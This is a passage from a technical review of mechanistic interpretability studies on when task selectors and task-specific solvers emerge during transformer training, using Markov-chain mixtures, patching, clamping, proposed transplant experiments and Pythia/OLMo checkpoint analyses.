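Patching gives stronger evidence for the task vector. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from chain A, saved the output of the second attention head, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain B. If the vector carries task identity, the network should use A's transition table but start from B's current state. Its output was similar to that of an ideal predictor that does this. Patching in the other direction had the corresponding effect. Patching also worked with 64 and 128 chains.

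This result shows that the decoder computes an answer for a new input according to the patched task, which is more specific than showing that the patch changes the output. In the two-state example, suppose A is the sticky chain, B is the restless one, and B is currently in state 1. After a successful patch, the network should predict another 1 with probability 0.9. If the vector carried A's last state instead of A's identity, the prediction would depend on where A's sequence ended.

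The task vector could still contain either a compressed record of the sequence's transitions, from which the decoder works out the chain, or the probabilities P(k | S) of the chains themselves. To distinguish these, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover the chain's identity or the observed transition frequencies from the vector. Vectors that encode one of these well also carry some information about the other, so they compared each result with that for vectors optimised to encode the other quantity. The network's vectors outperformed the comparison vectors on chain identity, as long as K was not too large for the network's width, but never on transition frequencies. They concluded that the vector encodes the posterior probabilities of the candidate tasks given the sequence.

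They also followed the vector during training. In a two-dimensional plot for 64 chains, vectors from the same chain formed diffuse clouds early on and well-separated clusters later. For a numerical measure they used mutual information, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the chain:

I(k; φ) = H(φ) − H(φ | k)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is log₂ K bits, which is 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate grew towards this maximum as training continued.

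The growth shows that the network gets better at telling chains apart, but the estimate is approximate. Gibson and colleagues recorded the first MLP's output for each possible pair, assumed that the second head averages these outputs, and treated the averages as normally distributed. They did not use the vectors the network produced on full sequences. They also left out the curve for 64 chains, which fell late in training, a drop probably caused by the method.

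The calculation also assumes that the first head attends to the previous state. It does once the network uses pairs, but not earlier, while the network counts single states or uses them to identify chains. At those earlier checkpoints, the estimate measures what could be inferred by averaging the pair vectors, which the network does not yet do. The curve therefore shows how the pair-based selector improves, but it cannot show when the first selector formed.

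### Whether the stored chains persist

When K is below about 94, the sequence of phases suggests that the network first stores the chains and selects among them by single states, then keeps the same stored chains but selects among them using better evidence. The formula for recall fits this account, because T_k is the same in both recall phases and only P(k | S) changes. Patching also supports it. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the output of the first attention head during the single-state phase, the network again recalled the patched chain and applied it to the current state. The network therefore had a working selector and chain-specific solvers before it used pairs.

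The circuits make it less likely that the stored chains stay in the same place. In the single-state phase, the first attention head averages the states, and both MLPs then recall the transition probabilities together. In the pair phase, the first MLP becomes part of the selector by encoding pairs for it, and recall depends mainly on the second MLP. The network may continue to recall the same probabilities while it rebuilds much of the computation that produces them.

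The published measurements also don't show whether the recalled probabilities improve, because predictions can get better either when the network identifies the chain more reliably or when it recalls the chain's probabilities more accurately. To separate the two, researchers could average the task vector over many sequences from one chain, which removes most of the uncertainty about which chain it is. They could then patch this average into the same checkpoint and compare the predictions for all ten current states with the chain's true probabilities. If the match was already close in the single-state phase, the solvers were complete by then and only the selector had to improve. Because the vector and the decoder come from the same checkpoint, mismatched representations would not affect the result.

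The order is harder to determine for the transition from counting single states to the first recall phase, because Gibson and colleagues did not separately measure when the model began storing the chains and when it began identifying them. Their behavioural results are compatible with the solvers forming slightly before the selector, slightly after it, or together with it, as in the toy model.

An ordinary probe could easily make it look as if the selector formed first. While the network is still counting single states, its first attention head already averages them over the sequence. Different chains visit the states at different rates, so a probe could probably identify the chain from this average, especially when there are few chains. But at this stage the network uses the average only to predict common states more often.

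A careless patching test would fail in the same way. If researchers copied the average from chain A into a sequence from chain B, the predictions would shift towards the states that A visits most, which could look like a change of task. Unlike a prediction from single-state counts, the prediction for a recalled chain depends on the current state. A study of when task selection forms should therefore check whether the patched network follows A's transition probabilities for each current state in the B sequence, as Gibson and colleagues did in the later phases.

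### Competition between strategies

Task selection happens within one prompt, while the weights stay fixed. In a network trained on 128 chains, the probability of the right chain starts at 1/128 and may come close to 1 after a hundred states. The word "selection" can also suggest the competition between counting and recall during training, when changes in the weights affect how the network handles prompts in general. For example, the same network might base its predictions 60 per cent on recall and 40 per cent on counting at one checkpoint, then 90 per cent on recall after further training.

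Park and colleagues approximated each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four competing strategies, and the fit was almost exact. Gibson and colleagues explained the boundary near 94 chains as the result of a race between recall from single states and the induction head, in which an early lead reinforces itself through the gate described earlier. Storing more chains takes longer, while the induction head takes about the same time to form for any K above the boundary, so it wins when there are many chains. Changing how quickly either strategy is learned also moves the boundary. The competition between strategies does not determine which chain a particular sequence came from.

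Park and colleagues found that the dominant strategy can also change with sequence length, so a fixed network may rely more on counting at one point in a prompt and more on recall at another. The network could therefore have a selector for chains that has little effect on the output at the position where researchers test it.

Competing strategies can also share components. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which in-context learning eventually gave way to a hybrid strategy that combines stored answers with information from the context. They found that both strategies use the same circuit in the second layer, and that this sharing may help in-context learning emerge. When strategies share components, removing a suspected selector may also damage a generic solver, so a fall in accuracy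 would not show which of them the network had been using.

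## Experiments that change training to test dependence

Even exact onset times would not show whether learning one component depends on another. If the selector appeared at step 1,000 and the task-specific solvers at step 2,000 in every run, the solvers might need the selector, or they might simply take longer to learn. If both appeared at step 1,000, each might need the other, or both might depend on a third ability, such as attending to the previous state. Ablating part of the finished network shows whether the network needs that part to produce its answers now, but not whether it needed that part to learn the rest.

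To test dependence, researchers have to change training and see whether the parts form at different times. If the solvers depend on the selector, supplying it from the start should make them form sooner, slowing its learning should delay them, and freezing it before it has learned anything should prevent them from forming. If the solvers do not depend on it, their timing should not change. The same interventions on the solvers test whether the selector depends on them. In the toy model, where each part depends on the other, a head start for either sped up the other.

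### Telling the network which chain it faces

Gibson and colleagues supplied task identity to their transformer while it trained on a mixture of Markov chains. The network learned a vector e_k for each chain k, and they added the true chain's vector to the input u of the second MLP, the part that recalls transition probabilities:

u → u + e_k

With few chains, the network learned to recall from single states faster than usual. With many chains, the induction head formed at its usual time, so the injection did not speed up learning in general. K₁*, the number of chains above which an induction head forms before recall, rose about tenfold from its normal value of about 94.

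The faster recall suggests that the difficulty of identifying the chain normally delays the stored solvers. The network may store the transition probabilities early but fail to retrieve the right ones, or it may store them slowly because it cannot learn a separate table for each chain until it can tell the chains apart.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by freezing all the weights of a checkpoint from ordinary training and training only the injected vectors. They would train vectors for the chains in the mixture and, as a control, for new chains. If the vectors improved predictions much more for the chains in the mixture, the network had already stored those chains' tables.

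The injection may also have supplied more than a selector would. Each vector has 64 trainable numbers, so it could encode part of its chain's transition table as well as the chain's label. Fixed random vectors would rule this out. The injection also identified the chain with certainty from the first state onward, whereas even an ideal selector would have to infer it from the sequence. A closer substitute for a selector would supply the probability of each chain given the states so far.

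### Why the threshold is a poor measure of dependence

In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues left recall alone and slowed the induction head. They did this by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state. If A is that attention weight, the modified network used

A_used = wA + (1 − w) · stop(A)

where stop(A) has the same value as A but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to A, so the network's predictions did not change, but the gradient through this weight shrank to a fraction w of its normal size. With w = 1/10 and training ten times as long, K₁* rose about twofold. The induction head formed later, while recall from single states kept its usual timing.

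K₁* can therefore rise even when the chains are no easier to identify or store, because it depends on which circuit wins the race. A rough calculation shows how this affects the tenfold figure. Suppose learning to recall K chains takes time cKᵃ and the induction head takes time τ. The two tie at

K₁* = (τ/c)^(1/a)

If task injection lowers c and K₁* rises tenfold, recall has become 10ᵃ times as fast, which is ten times if a is 1 but only about three times if a is ½. This calculation also leaves out that an early lead reinforces itself, so a small difference in speed can change the outcome. The faster recall with few chains is better evidence that selection was the obstacle, because the induction head does not win there even without task injection.

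Gradient reweighting could also test the selector directly. A selector that identifies chains from pairs of states relies on the same previous-state attention. With few chains, slowing that attention should prolong the phase in which the network selects by single states. If the stored probabilities still became accurate on schedule, they would not need the pair-based selector. This test works best with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels a uniform reduction, so researchers using Adam would have to lower the learning rate of the part they want to slow.

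### Fine-tuning early or late layers

Han and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B. They reasoned that if early layers identify the task and late layers carry it out, fine-tuning the early layers should improve task identification and help more than fine-tuning the late ones. For each of their two sets of tasks, they trained a separate copy on 10,000 samples, fine-tuning either the first ten or the last ten of the model's 32 layers. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

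The table gives the averages for prompts with four examples. It also includes results for the unmodified model when the prompt states the task. Task decodability (TD) is measured at layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bit strings.

| Condition | Parts of speech: TD | Parts of speech: accuracy | Bit strings: TD | Bit strings: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
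| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task stated in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the first ten layers raised both TD and accuracy more than fine-tuning the last ten, as Han and colleagues had predicted. But on bit strings, fine-tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy from 26.2 to 66.3 per cent with no change in TD.

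Activations at layer 13 or 15 do not depend on later layers, so TD could not have changed in that condition, and the constant score is not evidence that selection stayed the same. The last ten layers also contain attention heads, which may have learned to identify the operator from the examples. Measuring TD in the final layers before and after fine-tuning would show whether those heads had done so.

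The late layers may also have learned to answer without identifying the operator. Four examples contain twenty pairs of digits, so all four possible pairs appear in about 99 per cent of prompts. A network could therefore answer nearly all prompts correctly by copying each pair's result from the examples. Copying does not help in the parts-of-speech task, where the answer is a word from a new sentence. The same fine-tuning raised accuracy on that task only from 25.5 to 33.9 per cent. Prompts whose examples omit one of the query's pairs would test for copying.

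The part-of-speech results also suggest that fine-tuning the early layers did more than improve task selection. Stating the task raised TD to 0.97, slightly above the 0.95 from fine-tuning the first ten layers, but accuracy was 34.4 per cent with the task stated and 69.4 per cent with fine-tuning. If the model had lacked only the task's identity, stating it should have raised accuracy about as much as fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned layers may have become better at recognising nouns and verbs, or may have represented the task in a form that later layers could use more easily. The wording of the prompts that stated the task may also have inflated their TD.

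The improvement therefore cannot be credited to the selector alone, even though the later layers stayed frozen. The experiment also starts from a pretrained model that may already contain much of what it needs, so the results can show which layers are worth changing at that point, but not which ability had to form first.

### A loss that rewards task vectors

Yang and colleagues trained small regression transformers from scratch. Ordinary training produced task vectors that worked less well than the examples themselves. They added a second loss, the task vector prompting loss, to promote a strong vector at a place they chose in advance. Predictions from a patched vector and no examples were then about as good as predictions from many examples, and accuracy with examples in the prompt stayed about the same.

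The ordinary network already solved these regressions with a weaker task vector, so the added loss mainly changes how the network represents the task. Similar accuracy at the end of training does not show that task-specific solvers can form without selection.

The method could still test dependence if researchers compared how quickly the solvers improve with and without the extra loss. They would have to control which weights the loss trains, because a loss on predictions from a patched vector can improve both the layers that produce the vector and the layers that use it. If the loss did not update the later layers' weights, it could strengthen the selector without training the solvers directly.

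### What one task teaches the network about another

Selectors and solvers may also form together because both depend on something else the network must learn. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found evidence of such a shared component. They trained transformers on families of functions, such as linear and quadratic regression, and drew a new function from one family for each prompt. Here the family is the task, and solving it means estimating the function from the examples in the prompt.

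During the long initial plateau in the loss, the network could already tell the families apart. In one mixture, the weights of the linear functions averaged −0.5 and those of the quadratic functions had a positive average. The best prediction from the family alone, without estimating the function, is

linear: μ · x

quadratic: xᵀUx

where μ and U contain the average weights. The network's output closely matched the formula for the right family. It was using the examples to recognise the family but not yet to estimate the function.

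In this experiment, a selector formed well before the mature solvers, but not before all task-specific computation, because the two formulas already differ. The order is harder to interpret in another mixture Kim and colleagues tested, which combined linear regression with a parity task. The regression inputs were ordinary real numbers and the parity inputs were only +1 and −1, so the inputs alone were enough to identify the task family.

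A model trained only on linear regression took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau. When the training data mixed six task families, it left the linear regression plateau after 1,900 steps, even though each family supplied only a sixth of the sequences. This suggests that telling families apart was not the main difficulty, since adding families should then have lengthened the plateau. Kim and colleagues proposed that the families share some structure that is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several tasks makes it easier to learn. The effect is not universal, since mixing in a task based on random automata shortened the other tasks' plateaus but not its own.

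In one experiment, researchers trained a network on one task family, saved it as it left the plateau, and continued training it on a different family. It left the plateau on the second family sooner than a newly initialized network did. Training on one family gives a network no reason to learn to distinguish families, so the benefit probably came from a computation that the families share rather than from a task selector.

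The shared computation is apparently not just an induction head. Kim and colleagues also started from networks trained to do what an induction head does, which is find an earlier copy of a key and return the value beside it. This did not significantly shorten the plateaus. They did not identify the shared computation, so a selector and solvers that appear together may both have depended on it to form, and not on each other.

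### Holding part of a network fixed throughout training

Moving a whole network transfers everything it has learned. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more selective method called clamping. At every training step, clamping replaces chosen activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learns.

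They first illustrated the idea with three vectors, a, b and c, whose product has to match a target:

L = ½ Σ_{ijk} (a_i* b_j* c_k* − a_i b_j c_k)²

The stars mark the target values. When all three vectors are trained together from small values, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops suddenly. Fixing c at its target shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it. Fixing both b and c removes it, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. A plateau that disappears when parts are fixed at their targets is therefore a sign that several unfinished parts were slowing each other's learning.

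Singh and colleagues clamped parts of a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each prompt showed two labelled images of characters and a third image from one of the same two classes, with labels reassigned for each prompt. The network first learned to choose between the two labels at random, then formed an induction head that found the matching image and copied its label.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
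|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying in the second layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

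Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the sudden drop: the first layer's attention to the previous token, the matching of images, and the copying of labels. Adding more image classes slowed matching but not copying, and adding more labels did the reverse. A similar experiment on task selection could make tasks harder to tell apart in one run and harder to carry out in another, then check whether the first change slows only selection and the second slows only the solvers.

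These parts together form a generic solver, so the results do not show when a selector forms. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, it learned the task whichever head they kept, though more slowly than with all eight. Blocking a single head can therefore mislead, because another head can take over and the ability still forms. An experiment meant to block the selector has to block every route by which the network could learn the task's identity.

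### Transplanting a mature selector or mature solvers

A decisive experiment would supply each part separately to a fresh network and measure how long the other takes to form. Gibson and colleagues' mixture with 32 chains is a good setting, since they found that the second attention head outputs a task vector and the second MLP recalls the chain's probabilities from it. The experiment could go as follows:

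1. Train a donor network until it recalls all 32 chains reliably, then freeze it.
2. Start several fresh networks from the same random weights, with the same data in the same order.
3. Train one network normally. Train the others with one part supplied, or with a control in its place.
4. Save checkpoints often, and record when the missing part passes a fixed threshold.
5. Repeat everything with new random weights, for at least ten seeds.

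| Training run | Part held fixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Gives the usual learning times |
| Mature selector | The donor's task vector for the current sequence | Do solvers form sooner? |
| Scrambled selector | The donor's task vector for a sequence from a random chain | Same kind of signal, no information about the task |
| Mature solvers | The donor's second MLP and output matrix | Does the selector form sooner? |
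| Solvers for other chains | The same parts from a donor trained on 32 different chains | Equally mature, but wrong for these tasks |
| Untrained solvers | The same parts at their random starting weights | Equally few weights left to train |

Researchers can run the donor on each training sequence and replace the fresh network's task vector with the donor's. Unlike injecting the true chain, this supplies only what a network can infer from the states so far. Copying the donor's selector weights into the fresh network would be simpler, but it may fail because those weights are fitted to the donor's input format. Singh and colleagues likewise noted that fixing weights at their final values was not enough for their experiments, and they clamped activations instead.

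The solvers are harder to transplant. The donor's second MLP reads both the task vector and the current state, so researchers should also supply the current-state signal in the donor's format. Otherwise the fresh network would have to learn that format while it forms a selector, which could hide a real benefit from the transplanted solvers. Even with that signal supplied, the network must learn to write task vectors that the donor's solvers can read, so the measured speed-up may understate the benefit.

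In the runs that supply or scramble the task vector, the fresh network might identify the chain in another way. Its first attention head could average the states and pass the result through the first MLP to the second. Fixing that head's attention on the previous state in every run, including the normal one, would largely prevent this.

Researchers also need a fair way to date the selector and the solvers in the normal run, because either can go undetected while the other is missing. At each checkpoint, they can pass the donor's task vector to the network's own second MLP through a small linear map, trained separately so that it does not affect the network. If the network then predicts the chains correctly, it already has the solvers. To test for a selector, they can pass the network's own task vector to the donor's second MLP through another small map. Repeating both tests at step 0 shows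 how much the maps can achieve by themselves.

Dependence can be measured by supplying one part and dividing the other part's learning time by its learning time in the normal run. In the toy model, this ratio is about 0.15 whichever part is supplied. If only the solvers speed up, they depended on selection, but the selector did not depend on them in the same way. If only the selector speeds up, the reverse is true. If neither does, the two may form independently or both depend on a shared component. A speed-up counts only if it is clearly larger than in the matching controls. With ten seeds, a difference in the same direction every time would arise by chance only once in 512 experiments.

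A speed-up shows that one part helps the other form, but not that it is necessary. The scrambled selector tests whether solvers need a working selector to form. Researchers would train the network with scrambled vectors for several times the normal learning time, then freeze it and supply the correct vectors. If the network immediately predicted each chain's transitions, its solvers had formed without a working selector. If it could not, even with a newly trained linear map, it probably needed selection to learn them.

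## Checkpoints of pretrained language models

Ordinary text contains far more tasks than the mixtures described so far, and the boundaries between them are unmarked. Retraining a large language model under altered conditions is expensive, so researchers mostly study the checkpoints that some developers publish. These checkpoints can show when an ability appeared, but not whether it would have appeared without another ability.

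### Task decodability and accuracy in OLMo-7B

Han and colleagues measured task decodability (TD) and accuracy at checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model. They used the bit-string and parts-of-speech tasks, with four examples per prompt and 1,000 test items per task. TD and accuracy rose together during pretraining, but more gradually than in the small regression transformer. They suggested that the rise is gradual because a language model learns many tasks at once.

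The curves fit the view that selection and solving form together, but they are averages over tasks, and averaging can hide a lag within each task. Suppose task A becomes decodable at step 100,000 and the model solves it from step 200,000, while the model solves task B by copying from step 100,000 and B becomes decodable at step 200,000. Both averages then rise halfway at step 100,000 and the rest of the way at step 200,000, so the curves coincide even though selection and solving are 100,000 steps apart in each task.

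Averaging across tasks does not cancel lags in the same direction, but it can make them hard to see. If accuracy rises 10,000 steps after TD in every task, and the tasks' onsets are spread evenly over 300,000 steps, the averaged curves differ by only about 3 percentage points.

The tasks probably emerge at different points in training, since they differ so much in fully trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct clusters when the prompt had enough examples. Those for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with activations from control prompts whose answers were random. Patching in a task's average activation improved performance by up to about 14 per cent on well-separated tasks, but by about 2 per cent on overlapping ones. Han and colleagues conjectured that models encode AND and OR better because these operators are more common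 in language. Plotting decodability and accuracy over training for each of the twelve tasks would show whether common tasks also become decodable earlier, and whether accuracy improves immediately afterwards.

Accuracy in this experiment is also a poor measure of partial progress, because an answer counts only if it matches exactly. A model that gets each binary digit right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, gets only about a third of five-digit answers right (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This makes the solvers seem to form later than they do. However, a model can also do well on bit strings by copying, without a solver for any particular operator.

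### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning, terms that sound like selecting and solving but mean something else. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not contain.

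Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at successive checkpoints by changing the labels in the prompt. For a task that asks whether a film review is favourable, the three versions might look like this:

| Version | Labels on the example reviews | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "positive" and "negative", all correct | Either ability, or both |
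| Random | "positive" and "negative", assigned at random | Task recognition |
| Abstract | "@" and "#", used consistently | Task learning |

Neither score isolates a selector or a task-specific solver. To do well with random labels, a model has to recognize that the task is to judge reviews and know how to judge them, so the score combines selection with a stored solver. Selection is easy here because the words "positive" and "negative" almost name the task. With abstract labels, the model has to infer from the prompt what "@" stands for. It may still use a stored ability to judge reviews, but the mapping it learns is lost once the prompt is gone. A rise in task learning therefore does not show when a solver formed in the weights.

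Wang and colleagues tested six sizes of Pythia and five other open models, at 16 evenly spaced checkpoints plus the final one. They used 16 classification datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Between neighbouring checkpoints, they counted the two abilities as competing when one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point:

ΔTR · ΔTL < 0, with |ΔTR| > 0.01 and |ΔTL| > 0.01

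where ΔTR is the change in accuracy with random labels and ΔTL the change with abstract ones. They found such competition in every model they examined. It occurred in 37.5 per cent of intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and in 56 per cent for MiniCPM-2B.

These shares are weak evidence that gains in one ability cause losses in the other, because two scores that fluctuate independently also move in opposite directions about half the time. The shares also depended on the spacing of checkpoints. Using 32 checkpoints instead of 8 raised the share from 12.5 to 53 per cent for Pythia-6.9B and lowered it from 62.5 to 37.5 per cent for MiniCPM-2B.

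Wang and colleagues also found that models with more intense competition tended to end with lower accuracy (correlation −0.59). Model size may explain some of this, because competition was generally less intense in larger Pythia models.

The two abilities usually peaked at different checkpoints, but this doesn't show which emerged first, and the study doesn't report when either emerged. Evenly spaced checkpoints are also poorly suited to finding this out. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, so its checkpoints in this study were roughly 9,000 steps apart, and important attention heads form well before step 9,000.

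### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured when two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads, form in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues had earlier added up the outputs of function-vector heads to make a model perform a task without examples. Function-vector heads are the closest thing to a selector that anyone has followed through the pretraining of a language model.

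To score induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row. They measured how much attention each head paid, during the second pass, to the token that had followed the current one in the first pass. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' test, which inserts a head's average output into prompts with shuffled labels, and recorded the gain in the probability of the right answer y:

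S = P(y | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this over 37 tasks. Scores at eight checkpoints showed the same pattern in all seven models:

| Measure | Starts to rise | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score | About step 1,000 | Levels off or falls slightly |
| Accuracy with ten examples | About the same time | Rises gradually until the end |
| Function-vector score | About step 16,000 | Rises gradually until the end |

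The models began to benefit from examples about 15,000 steps before the function-vector score rose sharply. This looks like a generic solver forming first and a selector much later, as in several of the small transformers. The output matrix is unlikely to explain the delay, because its main reorganisation was over by about step 1,600 in the Pythia models that He and colleagues studied.

The function-vector score depends on the solver as well as the selector. It counts only gains in the probability of the right answer, so a head that carried task identity perfectly would score zero if the model could not yet do the task. The rise at step 16,000 may therefore mean that selectors had formed, that the solvers they trigger had formed, or both. The score also tests one head at a time, so it could miss early task information spread over many heads. Probing for task identity at the same checkpoints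 and measuring the answer probabilities for each task would help to separate these cases.

Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, along with those of the other induction heads, and then declined as their function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They offered two conjectures:

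- **Induction heads are an early form of function-vector heads.** Copying gives the model a simple way to use examples, and some heads later replace it with a more effective one. This explains the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.
- **Function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism.** A head's induction score then falls because its attention serves several purposes. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did great damage, which is hard to explain if the combination is essential.

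Yin and Steinhardt leaned towards the first conjecture. If it is right, part of the selector develops out of a generic solver. They proposed removing induction heads during training to test whether the later heads need the earlier ones, which the timing alone cannot show.

In fully trained models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. These models evidently make little use of those induction heads on these tasks, but may have relied on them earlier in training.

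The choice of behavioural measure also affects which heads seem to matter. Earlier research linked induction heads to in-context learning through the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In all but the smaller models, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, the reverse of the result for accuracy on tasks. A study that used the token-loss difference to date task selection could therefore date the emergence of copying instead.

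### A repeated name the model detects but cannot yet use

Language models can contain information well before they use it correctly. The best-documented case is indirect-object identification, the recipient-naming task that He and colleagues also used. In a prompt where Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the right answer is Mary, the name that occurs once. In mature models, some attention heads lower the score of the repeated name, so the task involves detecting the repetition and suppressing that name.

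*Detection Without Suppression* (ICML 2026) examined 15 training runs from two model families. In each, accuracy fell below chance before it recovered. During this dip, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 41 per cent of the time, yet a linear probe at a name's second mention detected the repetition with 99 per cent accuracy. The probe already reached about 89 per cent on randomly initialised weights, so most of its accuracy came from the input and the architecture, although training removed most of the remaining errors.

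The paper then replaced the activation at the second mention of the repeated name with one from a prompt in which no name repeats. It measured the effect on the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The patch raised this difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. The original activation therefore already affected the output during the dip, but it favoured the wrong name.

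Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, investigated why. They cite an earlier workshop paper of their own on the same sign change, and several of their numbers nearly match those above, so the two studies are probably not independent. In Pythia-160M, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, where the model chose correctly 32 per cent of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Dahiya and Blondin compared two replacements for the activation at the second mention, with these effects on the logit difference:

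| Activation at the second mention | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.75 | +3.79 |
| From a prompt without a repeated name | +0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random vector of the same length | +0.17 | −0.34 |

The random vector worked as well as the activation from another prompt, so the improvement at step 2,000 came from disrupting the original activation, not from supplying a different name. The experiment therefore cannot show which information in the original activation was harmful.

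More specific interventions suggested that the model was copying. At step 2,000, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of the model's 144 attention heads whose outputs favoured the repeated name. Replacing these outputs with averages from prompts without repetition raised the logit difference by 0.80. Changing only the name that the heads read at the first mention made their outputs favour the substituted name instead.

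The head that contributes most to suppression in the mature model was almost inactive at this point. From the end of the prompt, it gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second mention. A thousand steps later, that share had risen to 85 per cent.

Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's mature weights into the early checkpoint and left everything else as it was. They did the same with the corresponding heads in two larger models:

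| Model | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of gap to mature model closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 32% | 69% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 29% | 89% | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 36% | 81% | 41% |

The early models therefore already produced activations that a mature suppressing head could use, and much of what they lacked was a head that could use them. The transplant's success is informative because it might have failed if the two checkpoints had represented information differently. It closed only part of the gap, and other components may also have been immature.

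This experiment did not include further training after the transplant, so it does not show whether suppression needs copying in order to form, and Dahiya and Blondin leave that question open. Suppression may become useful only after other heads start to promote the repeated name, or the training data may determine the order in which copying and suppression form.

They also used the same intervention to compare groups of copying and suppressing heads in a separate 160M run, which had checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, while the suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. This gap may be exaggerated because Dahiya and Blondin chose the copying heads at the low point of accuracy, when copying did harm, and the suppressing heads at the end of training, when suppression was strong. Other heads could have done some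 suppressing earlier, though evidently not enough to keep accuracy above chance.

These studies concern detection within one task. Every prompt asks for the same thing, so the model has no task to select, and the probe detects a fact about the names in the prompt rather than task identity. The studies therefore offer an analogy to task selection but do not show when it forms. The analogous finding would be a checkpoint at which a probe can recognise XOR prompts but the model does worse on them than a generic solver would. Removing task identity from the activations would then improve the answers. A researcher who checked only whether patching made the answers worse would miss that task identity already affected them.

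### Similar timing across model sizes

Small models would be a poor guide to large ones if the order in which components form varied with model size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that several components appear after similar amounts of training data regardless of model size. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. At each checkpoint they looked for a circuit, a minimal set of connections that preserves at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. They then scored how strongly its attention heads performed specific functions.

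Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. At 2.1 million tokens per step, this is about step 1,000, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in indirect-object identification, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000), just before or while the models improved at the task. Tigges and colleagues point out that circuits from checkpoints where a model still performs poorly are generally not meaningful. This method would therefore probably miss a component that formed long before the behaviour it supports.

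Tigges and colleagues suggested that models may learn abilities in order of how often the training data require them. Since all Pythia models train on the same data, this would explain why model size makes so little difference. It would also make it harder to infer dependence from order, because a selector trained by many kinds of text could form before the solver for a rare task even if neither depended on the other.

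Individual heads were less stable than the timing. In Pythia-160M, one name-mover head acquired its function after 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion, while other heads took over. The model's method for identifying the indirect object stayed much the same. Researchers who trace one head back from the end of training may therefore learn when that head took on its function rather than when the model gained the ability. To find when a selector forms, they would do better to search all heads again at every checkpoint.

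These results come from a single model family, but later studies cover more. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks attention heads at ten checkpoints each in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, using six random seeds for each and 1,314 checkpoints in total. It measures how well three simple heuristics explain the models' predictions at each point in training: how common a word is, how likely it is after the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. None of these heuristics is specific to a task, so the phases in the title describe how general prediction develops. Finding when a task selector forms in the same runs would also require prompts from several easily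 confused tasks.

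## What the order shows about whether selection is a separate module

A module here means a part of the finished network that does one job and that researchers can damage, redirect or reuse without changing the rest. Onset times are evidence about how the network developed, so inferring from them that selection is a separate module takes extra steps, each of which can fail.

### Four tests

In the bit-string network, a selector that is a separate module would pass four tests:

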